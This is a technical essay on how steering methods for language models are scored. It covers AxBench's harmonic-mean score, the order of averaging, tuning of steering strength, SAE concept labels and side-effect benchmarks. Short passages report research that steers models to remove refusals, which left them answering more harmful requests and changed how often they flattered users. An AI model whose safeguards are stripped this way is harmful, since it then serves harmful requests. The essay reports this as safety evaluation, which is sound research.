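The formula goes back to the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, who in the 1970s defined effectiveness as E = 1 − F. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* recounts the problem van Rijsbergen started from, which is that no pair of precision and recall values is better than another in an absolute sense. Van Rijsbergen proposed using conjoint measurement, a theory for cases where two attributes jointly produce something that people can rank but not measure directly. Comfort, for example, depends on temperature and humidity. The theory gives the conditions that a person's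 ranking of the combinations must meet for the two attributes to have scales whose values can be added together.

For precision and recall, it has six conditions:

1. People can compare any two pairs, and their comparisons are consistent.

2. The attributes contribute independently. If more precision is better at one level of recall, it is better at every level.

3. Exchanges between precision and recall that leave someone indifferent still do so when they are combined.

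4. The scales are fine enough that a change in one attribute can be offset exactly by a change in the other.

5. Both attributes matter.

6. No difference is so large that repeated smaller ones could never add up to it.

*Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (2022) singles out the first two. It describes independence as meaning that choosing a different fixed recall can't remove the differences in effectiveness that come from varying precision.

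If a ranking meets the conditions, it can be reproduced by adding two scales, one for each attribute, but the conditions don't determine which scales. The F-measure meets them because ranking by F is the same as ranking by −α/P − (1 − α)/R, which has one term for each attribute. The ordinary average also meets them, as does the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as a sum of logarithms.

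Van Rijsbergen also assumed decreasing marginal effectiveness: someone who gives up some precision for a gain in recall will give up less for the next equal gain. This rules out the arithmetic mean, which always trades precision for recall at the same rate, but still allows the geometric mean. The user also chooses the weight, α, by setting β, which expresses how much more important recall is than precision. Van Rijsbergen defined α as 1/(β² + 1). With β = 2, small equal gains in precision and recall are worth the same when recall is twice as high as precision.

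Precision and recall have a special feature that favours the harmonic mean: they are fractions with the same numerator. Precision is hits divided by pages returned, and recall is hits divided by relevant pages. Their harmonic mean is therefore 2 × hits / (returned + relevant), or 16/50 in the example, which is a natural measure of how much the two sets overlap. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, mentions a set-theoretic reason for the formula and notes that the harmonic mean often suits rates.

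### Whether the derivation covers judge ratings

The three steering ratings have no common numerator. A fluency rating of 1 is not a rate, and its reciprocal has no obvious meaning. The F-measure's derivation can therefore justify the overall score only through the six conditions.

The harmonic mean violates independence when a rating is zero. With relevance and fluency at 2, raising the concept rating from 0 to 2 raises the score from 0 to 2. With fluency at 0, the same change leaves the score at 0, so whether the concept rating makes a difference depends on the value at which fluency is fixed. This problem barely arises for search engines, because precision and recall are both zero when a search returns no relevant documents and both positive when it returns at least one. The three ratings can reach zero separately. In 18 of the 27 possible combinations, or two-thirds, at least one rating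 is zero while another is positive, and the original argument did not have to cover such cases.

Users may well not care how vividly gibberish refers to the bridge. If so, their preferences violate independence, an additive theory is the wrong model of them, and the zero rule would need a separate defence.

Three levels are also too coarse for the fourth condition. A response with concept and relevance ratings of 1 and a third rating of 2 scores 1.2. If its concept rating rose to 2, relevance would have to fall to 0.67 to keep the score at 1.2, and the judge can't give that rating. With only three levels, any formula that treats the ratings alike and rises with each of them puts responses without a zero in the same order, because the order depends only on the number of 2s. Ranking these responses individually therefore can't show whether the harmonic mean is better than the other formulas.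 The formulas differ in the gaps between their scores, which matter only when one averages the scores.

The derivation does not support averaging overall scores either. If its conditions held, the negative of the sum of the ratings' reciprocals would be on an interval scale. The overall score would not be, because dividing 3 by that sum stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Averaging the sums instead would not work, because a single zero rating makes the sum infinite.

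The assumption of decreasing marginal effectiveness carries over best. With the other ratings held at 2, raising the concept rating from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the harmonic mean, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.5. It seems reasonable to give more credit for mentioning the concept at all than for mentioning it better.

*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* objects that van Rijsbergen's original argument is somewhat circular, because precision and recall are already measures of effectiveness, and that he never established what kind of scale they have. The circularity is less of a problem for steering, since nobody would treat fluency alone as a measure of steering effectiveness. The objection about scale applies fully, because the spacing of the ratings is unknown.

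Conjoint measurement could still be useful if researchers started with people's choices between pairs of steered responses. Those choices could help set the weights, and they would also show whether independence holds. If it does, they would help determine both the spacing of the ratings and the formula for combining them. The experiment would not be large, because there are only 27 combinations of ratings.

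#### Later criticism

Powers criticizes the F-measure more strongly than most critics do, arguing that it is based on a mistake and that its flawed assumptions make it unsuitable in most contexts. Two narrower criticisms are easier to apply to steering.

*Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* says that decreasing marginal effectiveness makes the F-measure fairly robust, since a system with very low precision or recall gets a low value whatever the weight α is. But it also finds that the measure can be overly sensitive to small changes in α. The overall score shows both tendencies in an extreme form. All 19 combinations with a zero stay at 0 under any positive weights, so the choice of weights affects only responses with no zero. For those, a weight above one half on the concept rating would put 2, 1, 1 ahead of 1, 2, 2, reversing the usual order.

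Second, an ordinary F-measure depends on how common the target is. *Steering LLMs?* corrects for this when it uses an F-measure to match SAE features to labels. Without the correction, a feature that responds to 80% of the texts with a label and 10% of those without has an F-measure of 0.84 if half the texts have the label, but 0.14 if one in a hundred does. Steering scores have a similar weakness, because some concepts appear in ordinary answers without steering. A list with more of these concepts would give every method a higher score.

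### Averaging before or after

A benchmark can take the harmonic mean of each response's ratings and then average the results, or average each rating across responses and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose a method gives two answers to the $10 question. The first is good advice that doesn't mention the bridge, rated 0, 2, 2. The second is a fluent history of the bridge that ignores the question, rated 2, 0, 2. If the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings first, both answers score 0, and so does the method. If it averages the ratings first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the method scores 1.2.

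Averaging each rating across responses before taking the harmonic mean never gives a lower score than taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging, because a high rating in one response can make up for a low one in another. The harmonic mean is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average ratings is at least the average of its values. For example, three responses rated (0, 2, 2), (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0) all fail, and each has a harmonic mean of 0. Averaging first gives 1.33 for every rating, and therefore a score of 1.33, which is above the maximum of 1.091 on the steering leaderboard kept by Wu and colleagues.

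The order of the two steps can also decide which method wins. Let half of method A's responses be perfect and the other half lack only the concept, while every response from method B gets 1, 1 and 2:

| | Harmonic mean of each response, then average | Average each rating, then harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Method B | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Taking the harmonic mean for each response before averaging suits steering better, since users read one response at a time and can't combine the concept from one with the relevance of another. Averaging first makes more sense for a profile like Park and Kim's, where each ability has its own test and the total describes the model rather than any single answer.

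### Which papers use which order

The wording of the AxBench paper suggests computing the harmonic mean for each response before averaging, but does not state the order explicitly. The instructions on its code page explain how to choose the steering strength but do not specify the order either. A later paper, *Steering LLMs?*, describes the AxBench score as a harmonic mean for each generation, followed by an ordinary mean over the dataset. Yang and colleagues, who also wrote later and follow AxBench, compute the score for each response and state that they do not compute it from averaged ratings.

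In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe averaging each rating over a concept's five test responses before taking the harmonic mean of the three averages. They then average the results over concepts. A concept gets 0 only if all five responses have a zero on the same rating. If one response is perfect and the other four get zero for the concept but full marks on the other two ratings, the concept's score is 0.86. Taking the harmonic mean for each response and then averaging would give 0.4.

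They set their results beside the published AxBench figures for the larger Gemma model:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with selected features, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE scores, which they attribute to better feature selection. But compared with their own rerun without selection, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the difference from AxBench was already present in that rerun.

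They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions, or because ratings by an external language model are unstable. Averaging the ratings before taking the harmonic mean is another plausible cause. If one response in ten were perfect, the others lacked only the concept, and successes were scattered at random, scoring each response separately would give 0.20, while averaging the ratings of five responses at a time would give about 0.39. If instead a few concepts always worked and the rest never did, both orders would give 0.20. SAE successes probably do cluster by concept to some extent, because a direction with a wrong label will tend to fail on every instruction. The order therefore probably matters less than in the scattered case, but we can't tell how much less from the published averages. The rerun also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another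 way of choosing the steering strength.

The AxBench leaderboard lists the selected SAE features at 0.508, just below ReFT-r1's 0.543, but the two scores are not comparable because only ReFT-r1's comes from the original procedure. At layer 31 the selected features appear to beat ReFT-r1 by 0.07, but scoring each response separately before averaging could only lower their result or leave it unchanged, so the lead might disappear. Comparing the selected features with Arad and colleagues' own rerun is much safer, because both figures use the same judge and the same order of averaging. Even there, the size of the gain depends partly on the order of averaging, since selection may change how the successes are spread over concepts.

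Yang and colleagues' scoring is closer to AxBench's, with the same formula, order and judge model. However, they wrote their training examples and steering prompts with a different language model and chose one strength per method using the full set of test prompts. *Steering LLMs?* also keeps the formula and order, but takes its concepts from Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", so its absolute scores depend on how readily those topics come up. It avoids much of this problem by running its own prompting baseline on the same concepts.

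The order of averaging is the easiest of these differences to remove, because anyone who has saved the three ratings for each response can compute both versions without generating or judging new text.

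## How tuning and concept labels enter the score

A method's score in the AxBench table also depends on how the steering strength is set and on the words that describe the concept. Either can greatly change the method's rank.

The method in last place is a good example. Training a supervised steering vector means looking for one vector that makes the example responses more likely when it is added to the activations. Wu and colleagues trained it at a fixed strength of 1, and it averaged 0.026. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, set two of its scores beside those of later versions with the same training objective:

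| Strength during training | Strength during the test | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | Selected for each concept | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Drawn at random from ten values | Selected for each concept | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Learned together with the vector | The learned value | 0.736 | 0.821 |

ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.630 in the same two settings. So a trained vector comes out far below ReFT-r1 or above it, depending largely on how the researchers handled a single number. (The versions may differ in other training details too.)

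### Fourteen strengths and five instructions

AxBench tunes the strength of every method that has an adjustable one. For each concept, it tries 14 strengths on all ten instructions, for a total of 140 responses, and keeps the strength with the highest average overall score on the five tuning instructions. Prompting and finetuning have no strength to adjust, so they get one response per test instruction.

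Searching for the best steering strength helps the adjustable methods, because it optimises them for the same score that later ranks them. One could do the same for prompting by writing 14 steering prompts per concept and keeping the one that scores best on five instructions. Prompting ranked first in early 2025 without such a search, so the search can't explain its lead, but it could explain some of the later results in which other methods beat prompting. RePS, which also selects its strength, beats prompting by 0.058 on the smaller model at layer 10, and a search over prompts might close a gap of that size.

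The search also has a cost for the methods that go through it, because five responses are very little to choose from. Suppose every response scores either 1.5 or 0. At a method's best strength, half of the responses score 1.5, and at each of the other 13 strengths three in ten do. If all the responses vary independently and ties are broken at random, one can calculate what happens on average:

| | Average overall score |
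|---|---|
| The best strength, over many responses | 0.75 |
| Any other strength, over many responses | 0.45 |
| The selected strength, on the five responses used to select it | 1.04 |
| The selected strength, on five new responses | 0.53 |

The search finds the best steering strength only 26% of the time. Usually it picks one of the 13 worse strengths because that strength scored highest by chance in its run of five.

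An oracle score is computed from the same responses used to select the steering strength, while a held-out score uses responses that played no part in that choice. In this example the two differ by 0.51, which is about as large as ReFT-r1's published average. The oracle score is higher than the method can sustain, but the held-out score is lower than a developer with more data would get. Using fifteen tuning instructions instead of five would raise the chance of finding the best strength to 48% and the held-out score to 0.59.

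The real gap is probably smaller than this. Neighbouring strengths tend to give similar text, so picking the wrong one often lowers the score only slightly, and a concept that suits one strength will often suit the next. But the direction of the errors doesn't depend on how similar neighbouring strengths are, which is a reason not to put held-out and oracle scores in one table. AxBench, for instance, reports held-out scores, while *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* reports oracle scores.

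Testing on new instructions only guards against choosing a setting because of lucky responses. The same judge scores both halves, so if it tends to overrate the concept in strongly steered text, the search will favor stronger steering and the held-out score will be inflated too.

### One strength per concept or one per method

Other benchmarks search less. Yang and colleagues choose a single strength for each method. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, because a deployed system can't retune itself for every new kind of prompt, but they choose the strength on data used for nothing else.

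| | What shares a strength | Data used to choose it | What the choice maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One concept | Five instructions, with five others for the test | Overall score |
| Yang and colleagues | All concepts for a method | The full set of English test prompts | Overall score |
| Ding and colleagues | All tests for a method | Separate calibration data from several datasets | A measure of control, at a fixed quantile across the datasets |

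Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the steering strength on the test prompts may make their scores somewhat optimistic. The effect should be small, because they make one choice based on a large average instead of 500 choices based on tiny ones. If the standard error is at most 0.02, as it would be for 2,500 independent responses, the highest score among 14 equally good strengths would be too high by only about 0.03. That error matters when two methods differ by 0.01 but not when they differ by 0.3.

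When several strengths score about the same on the calibration data, Ding and colleagues prefer one whose neighbours also score well over an isolated peak. This rule would suit AxBench's search too, since a strength that wins while both its neighbours fail has quite possibly won by chance.

Using the same strength for every concept is a problem because concepts differ in how much steering they need. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched over both the layer and the strength, with 50 trials for each concept. Some concepts had a broad range of settings that worked well, while for others a small change from the best setting made the results much worse. A low score at a fixed setting may therefore mean that the vector is poor or that a good vector was tested at the wrong setting.

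AxBench searches over strengths but fixes the layer, which can matter just as much. ReFT-r1 loses more than a third of its score between layers 20 and 31 of the larger model. Robertson and colleagues suggest narrowing down the layers without any steering, by measuring how closely the activation differences from many pairs of prompts agree in direction at each layer. Searching only the 15 layers with the best agreement cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

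How much searching is fair depends on the claim. An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a direction can produce a concept should search settings thoroughly for each concept and test on new instructions, because a failure at a bad setting is weak evidence against the direction. A developer who has to steer thousands of concepts will probably not generate 140 responses for each, so a score with one strength per method is closer to the results they would get. Reporting both scores would be informative, because a large difference would mean that the method works but needs tuning for each concept.

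Learning the strength during training avoids having to choose it, with seemingly little loss in score. The version by Bao and colleagues needs no search for individual concepts and beat the searched version by 0.073 and 0.033 in the table above. With the preference-based objective that RePS uses, the differences were 0.013 and −0.006. Bao and colleagues still had to set the learning rates and starting values by a grid search on three development concepts, which they estimate could take up to 768 extra runs, about as much as selecting strengths for 55 vectors.

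### Labels that only one method depends on

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the labels. Automated labelling pipelines of this kind give a language model texts that activate a feature and prompt it to describe what the texts have in common. A typical label is "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

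A concept label that misdescribes its SAE direction lowers only the SAE method's score, because the direction existed before the label. DiffMean, ReFT-r1, finetuning and prompting all target the labelled concept, since a language model writes their training examples or steering prompt to fit the label.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and they call the poor SAE result "at least partially a reflection of the limitations of auto-interpretability".

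A variant called SAE-A ignores the label's own feature and uses the one whose activity best separates training texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. Poor concept recognition therefore doesn't fully explain the benchmark's SAE result. A feature, like the linear probe, can be good at recognising a concept and still be no use for producing it.

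### Selecting features by what they do to the output

Arad and colleagues distinguish between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. For example, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary". When they turned it up strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about anything primary. A label based on what activates this feature would be accurate, but steering with the feature would still fail to produce the labeled concept.

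They therefore give each feature an output score, in two steps. They first multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into predictions, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. Then they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up, and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, the output score is approximately

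(1 − r/V) × p

The exact version subtracts the same quantity for the unsteered model, which is usually close to zero. The "primary" feature gets 0.000005. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 gets 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

On AxBench, Arad and colleagues removed every feature with an output score below a threshold and averaged over the rest. Their 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model, nearly three times AxBench's 0.191, comes from a threshold of 0.1. (Part of that gain was already there in their rerun without any selection.)

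The improvement is real for the features that remain, but the filter removes concepts along with their features. The published averages limit how many concepts can have survived. At layer 20, the rerun without selection averaged 0.293 over all concepts, while the concepts that survived the filter averaged 0.546. Assuming both averages come from the same responses, the share that survived is 0.293/0.546, or 54%, if the removed concepts all scored 0, the lowest possible score. The share is smaller if any of them scored higher. Under that assumption, the filter removed at least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 and at least 18% at layer 31.

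This filtering makes the comparison with ReFT-r1's 0.630 hard to interpret, because ReFT-r1 had to steer all 500 concepts. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, because their features promote a few recognisable words, and a model can work "hair" into an answer more easily than an abstract pattern. Rescoring both ReFT-r1 and prompting on the same concepts would show whether they are easier. If the removed concepts counted as failures instead, the filtered SAE method couldn't score above 0.293, because removing a feature doesn't improve the others.

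The headline figure is also partly an oracle score, because it is the best result from four thresholds tried on the test concepts. At layer 20, the score fell from 0.373 at a threshold of 0.001 to 0.338 at 0.01, then jumped to 0.546 at 0.1. At layer 31, it rose steadily from 0.387 to 0.470, so the effect is unlikely to be entirely luck.

The filter has a good defence. Somebody with a catalogue of thousands of features wants to know which ones to trust, and the output score can help identify unreliable ones before any steering. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature. In a separate experiment, removing the same number of features at random brought no significant improvement. However, that experiment measured success by counting how often the tokens the feature promotes appeared in the text, which is close to what the output score predicts. The AxBench result is better evidence because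 its judge checks the text for the concept in the label.

### Labels from people's own tags

*Steering LLMs?* replaces the automatic labels with Stack Exchange tags, which users chose for their own posts on 11 forums from cooking to physics. For each feature and tag, the procedure predicts that a post has the tag if the feature is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, then compares the predictions with the real tags. It ignores tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best matches.

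The test then follows AxBench but uses more data for tuning. Each pair of feature and tag gets 20 instructions and 20 possible strengths. Repeated cross-validation selects the strength on three-quarters of the responses and scores the remaining quarter, so the result is still held-out but less noisy than a single split into five instructions for selection and five for scoring. The paper says that it differs from AxBench by selecting a strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one value for all features. But Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they chose the strength separately for every concept, so selecting it for each feature can't be a source of the improvement.

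On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA did in the original table, around 0.6 on the same model. That is a large rise from 0.19 and 0.14, and it held at layer 17, which was not used to develop the procedure. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so the new setup alone didn't produce the gain. The intervention method alone didn't produce it either. The paper sets a feature's activation to a fixed value, as Anthropic did, and this scored lower than adding the direction in AxBench's own tests (0.088 against 0.165).

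Prompting still scored higher than SAE features, and it also improved with the new labels, because "baseball" is easier to ask for than a typical Neuronpedia label. This weakens the comparison between SAE features and LoRA, since the LoRA score comes from the old concepts. LoRA might also have improved with simpler labels, and the two methods would then no longer look nearly equal. The comparison with prompting is more reliable because both methods used the same labels. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE features and prompting mostly closed.

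Choosing the 50 best matches also limits the claim. AxBench drew features at random, whereas this procedure selects, from about 131,000 features, the ones that fit some tag well. The result shows that an SAE contains features that steer well and that one can find them, but not that a developer who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it.

Even good labels don't remove every problem with the judge. *Steering LLMs?* includes examples in which the steered text matched or nearly matched its label but still received a concept rating of 0.

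### What the original SAE score measured

The score of 0.165 measures how well steering works when one picks a random feature, trusts the label a language model wrote for it, and steers with its direction. Random features in *Steering LLMs?* did about as badly, which supports the score as a measure of that procedure. The procedure was also reasonable to test in early 2025, when people usually found features by looking up their labels. Some SAE directions steer poorly and others steer quite well, so the broader conclusion many readers drew, that SAE directions are poor at steering, no longer holds. An average over random features mostly reflects how common the good ones are.

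Separating the effects of labels and features is harder, because it requires testing both random and selected features with both automatic and human labels. *Steering LLMs?* ran part of this comparison by giving random and selected features their Neuronpedia labels. The selected features steered better, even when the selection procedure left out the output score. This suggests that the features themselves make the difference, but the selected features probably also had better automatic labels, because a language model can easily label a feature that closely matches a human tag.

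AxBench favored SAEs in one respect, because it built its concept list from SAE features, so every concept had a feature with exactly that label. Someone who starts from their own concept may find no such feature, or several that nearly fit. To test how useful SAEs are to that person, one could write the concept list without looking at any SAE. The SAE user would then search the labels, check output scores and tune the strength, and any concept with no usable feature would score 0. Prompting and finetuning would use the same list and the same number of tuning responses.

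## What the score leaves out

AxBench tunes the steering strength on the overall score, so the tuning can harm qualities the score doesn't measure. For example, the search will choose a stronger vector that puts the bridge into more answers even if it also makes the model worse at arithmetic.

### Damage elsewhere in the model

Yang and colleagues published their comparison of 23 methods in October 2026 as a benchmark suite called SteerScope. They steer a model towards one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and then give it tests that mostly have nothing to do with that concept. The unsteered model answers the same questions for comparison. Eleven measures count as side effects:

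| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency rating |
| Abilities | Relevance rating; following checkable instructions (IFEval); language understanding (SuperGLUE); knowledge (MMLU); the easiest level of a set of maths problems (MATH) |
| Safety and reliability | Share of harmful requests answered; share of harmless requests refused; two measures of social bias (BBQ); avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |

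Only the fluency and relevance ratings also enter AxBench's overall score.

To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues first calculate the damage on each measure:

d = (unsteered result − steered result) / s

Here s is the width of the scale, which is 2 for the two ratings and 1 for everything else. Where a lower result is better, as with harmful requests answered, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive d always means damage. The composite side effect is the average of eleven values, each of which is d averaged over concepts. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5, MMLU accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.62 and nothing else changes, the two d values are 0.20 and 0.08, and the composite is 0.28/11, or about 0.025.

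A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method that acts at every layer, shows why the extra measures matter. On 50 concepts with English prompts, it raised the overall score by 0.95 on the smaller Gemma 2 model and 1.18 on the larger one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting, so it is the better method by AxBench's standard. At the strength chosen for its overall score, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 and 1.30 points but had composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, an average loss of 11 or 12 percent of each measure's range. Across both models, Yang and colleagues found no activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect than prompting.

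This result doesn't prove that prompting is better. It means that nothing beat prompting on both counts at once, and A-PSR still delivers more of the concept. A developer who needs the bridge in every answer and never asks the model for anything else might reasonably choose A-PSR. (Prompting kept its position under nearly all of a million random reweightings of the eleven measures, except when the weights fell on just a few of them.)

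The overall score does not measure most of the damage A-PSR causes. Based on A-PSR's losses on the 50 concepts, relevance and fluency account for about a quarter of its composite side effect on the smaller model and about a tenth on the larger. These shares are approximate because the composite covers up to 500 concepts, but even a large error would leave most of the damage in the other nine measures.

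The composite can hide damage because improvements cancel it. If steering makes a model refuse 20 more of every 100 harmful requests and 20 more of every 100 harmless ones, one refusal measure improves by 0.20, the other worsens by 0.20, and the composite doesn't change. Normalising by scale width also makes unlike losses count equally. TruthfulQA offers two answers per question here, so a model with an accuracy of 0.60 can lose only 0.10 before it does no better than guessing. A relevance rating could lose the same 0.10 after normalisation if one answer in ten went from clearly on topic to completely off topic.

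#### Whether one kind of damage predicts another

The missing measures would matter less if the methods that keep answers relevant and fluent also avoided other side effects. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this by ranking the methods separately on each side effect, at the strength chosen for the overall score, and correlating the rankings. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and generally stronger on the larger one. False refusal, the share of harmless requests the model turns down, was the outlier, with weak or negative correlations with most other measures.

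They suggest that the larger model can solve harder problems that draw on several abilities at once, so damage to a shared ability lowers several results together. The smaller model fails many of these problems even without steering, so steering can lower its results less. False refusal may have a simpler explanation. A model steered into talking about bridges may refuse less often, whether or not it can still do arithmetic.

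Even the stronger agreement is probably less useful than it looks, because several of the 23 methods barely steer at all and so do little damage of any kind. Mixing them with powerful methods produces agreement between rankings, just as pooling weak and strong methods made the AxBench judges look more consistent. Someone choosing between two powerful methods would learn more from the correlation among methods that express the concept about equally well.

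Some weak steering interventions on the smaller model also raised accuracy on MMLU, an unrelated test, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction. A general disturbance would do about the same harm in both directions, so the effect seems to depend on how a particular concept is connected to the knowledge being tested.

#### Changes that exams don't show

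Exams cover only part of what a model does. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with five activation methods to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or remove refusals, and measured what happened to the model's other behaviour. Their benchmark covers nine safety perspectives with 18 datasets. (They remove refusals to test how easily steering can break a model's safeguards.)

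They score success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

effectiveness = (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. When there are several datasets, they average the values. They measure unintended changes by squaring the change on each dataset outside the target, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They call this root mean square "entanglement". Changes of +0.2 and −0.2 give an entanglement of 0.2, whereas SteerScope's composite would show no net damage. A disadvantage is that entanglement also counts improvements as damage.

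Moral and political judgments changed most, along with social behaviours such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation. Entanglement for these groups exceeded 10% on a Llama model and was about 5% on a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% in every case. The largest single loss in social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

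SteerScope does not measure flattery or political opinion, and nearly half of its measures concern abilities. If the pattern seen when removing refusals carries over to concept steering, even SteerScope's eleven side-effect measures miss some of the largest changes. The pattern may not carry over completely, since removing refusals is a very different intervention from adding mentions of a bridge to an answer.

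When tuning, Siu and colleagues normally discard any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a set amount. When they removed this filter and selected only for performance on the target behaviour, steering against refusals and hallucinations became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. AxBench has no such filter, although its fluency and relevance ratings penalise the most obvious damage.

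Applying the intervention only to prompts that resemble the target cases usually gave a better trade-off, but the result was not always safe. Steering the Llama model this way to stop it from contradicting the text it was given also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, more openly biased and less reliable on simple moral questions.

### Control under changed conditions

AxBench tests steering on everyday instructions in their original wording, but users may add a role, change the format or write in another language. Ding and colleagues ran three tests on every method, keeping each method at one fixed strength. Their questions have two options, one of which shows the target behaviour, and the main measure is the average probability the model assigns to that option.

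| Test | What a method must achieve |
|---|---|
| Control | A probability of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model, plus minimum accuracy gains and limited variation |
| General ability | A loss of no more than 0.02 in accuracy on other benchmarks |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the original probability under the worst changed condition |

Two steering methods, CAA and ITI, were each tested on four models using questions about refusal. CAA computes a difference of means from paired answers, and ITI uses the direction of a linear classifier. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control test. CAA passed the ability test on all four models, and ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness test.

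That one pass is not very reassuring. The worst condition was Base64, which encodes a sentence as an unreadable string of characters. It lowered the probability from 0.58 to 0.48, and the method passed because it kept 83% of its original score. On Llama-2-7B, CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed because it kept only 66%, although both methods ended close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With two options, any method that starts at 0.62 or lower can lose all its control and still pass. A better measure would be how much of the gain over the unsteered model survives when both are tested on the changed prompt.

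Another reason the Base64 failures are hard to interpret is that models of this size may be unable to read the encoding, whatever the vector does. That would explain why the probability under Base64 lies between 0.46 and 0.51 in all 16 results that Ding and colleagues report for these two methods on questions about refusal and hallucination.

Milder prompt changes are better evidence of fragility. On the hallucination questions, ITI raised the probability on Llama-2-7B from 0.59 to 0.83. When the answer options were numbered 1 and 2 instead of A and B, the probability with ITI was only 0.68. If the new numbering didn't affect the unsteered model, ITI lost more than half its gain to a change that most users wouldn't notice. Prompt changes can also improve results. On the refusal questions, a preamble about an AI governance body raised CAA's result on Llama-2-13B from 0.75 to 0.86.

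Whether A-PSR beats prompting can also depend on the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues retrained the methods on 24 examples per concept instead of 144, keeping the strengths they had chosen with the full data. A-PSR's average gain in overall score was then 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger, compared with 0.79 and 1.06 for prompting, which needs no training examples. Someone with little training data for a new concept would probably do better with a prompt.

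### Variety and precision

The overall score leaves out arithmetic and Base64, which arguably have little to do with inserting a concept, but it also leaves out some things that are part of inserting one.

The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, whereas "animals" covers thousands. A method that answers every request with a story about a dog could get ratings of 2, 2 and 2 each time. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, test for this with six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They compare ten ways of finding a concept inside a model. Some give one direction, while others give a region with room for many animals. For each prompt, the benchmark draws 30 points from whatever the method found and moves the model's activations towards each of them in turn:

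h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Here h is the original activation, s is the sampled point and α is the strength. A language model then lists every animal in the responses with its category.

The diversity score adds two entropies, one for individual animals and one for categories, each scaled from 0 to 1. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each item's share of mentions. With four categories, a model that mentions only mammals gets 0 for the category part. A model that splits its mentions equally between mammals and birds gets 0.5, and one that covers all four categories equally gets 1.

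Appapogu and colleagues report in a footnote that they first tried the usual method of adding αz to the activations, and that the responses often collapsed to a few members of the concept. Many of AxBench's scores come from this form of steering, and AxBench cannot penalise the collapse.

They therefore used the blended form even for single directions. These are some of the average results for Gemma-3-1B. Their published totals appear to use different orders of averaging, so the last two columns are harmonic means recalculated from the average ratings:

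| Method | Concept | Diversity | Three AxBench ratings | With diversity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, several directions | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| Prompting | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| DiffMean, one direction | 0.63 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Prompting leads single-direction DiffMean by 0.16 on the three ratings, but by only 0.01 when the score includes diversity. The small model apparently repeats the same few examples when prompted for an animal. On larger models, prompting generally scored higher even with diversity included, so the narrower lead is partly due to a weakness of the small model.

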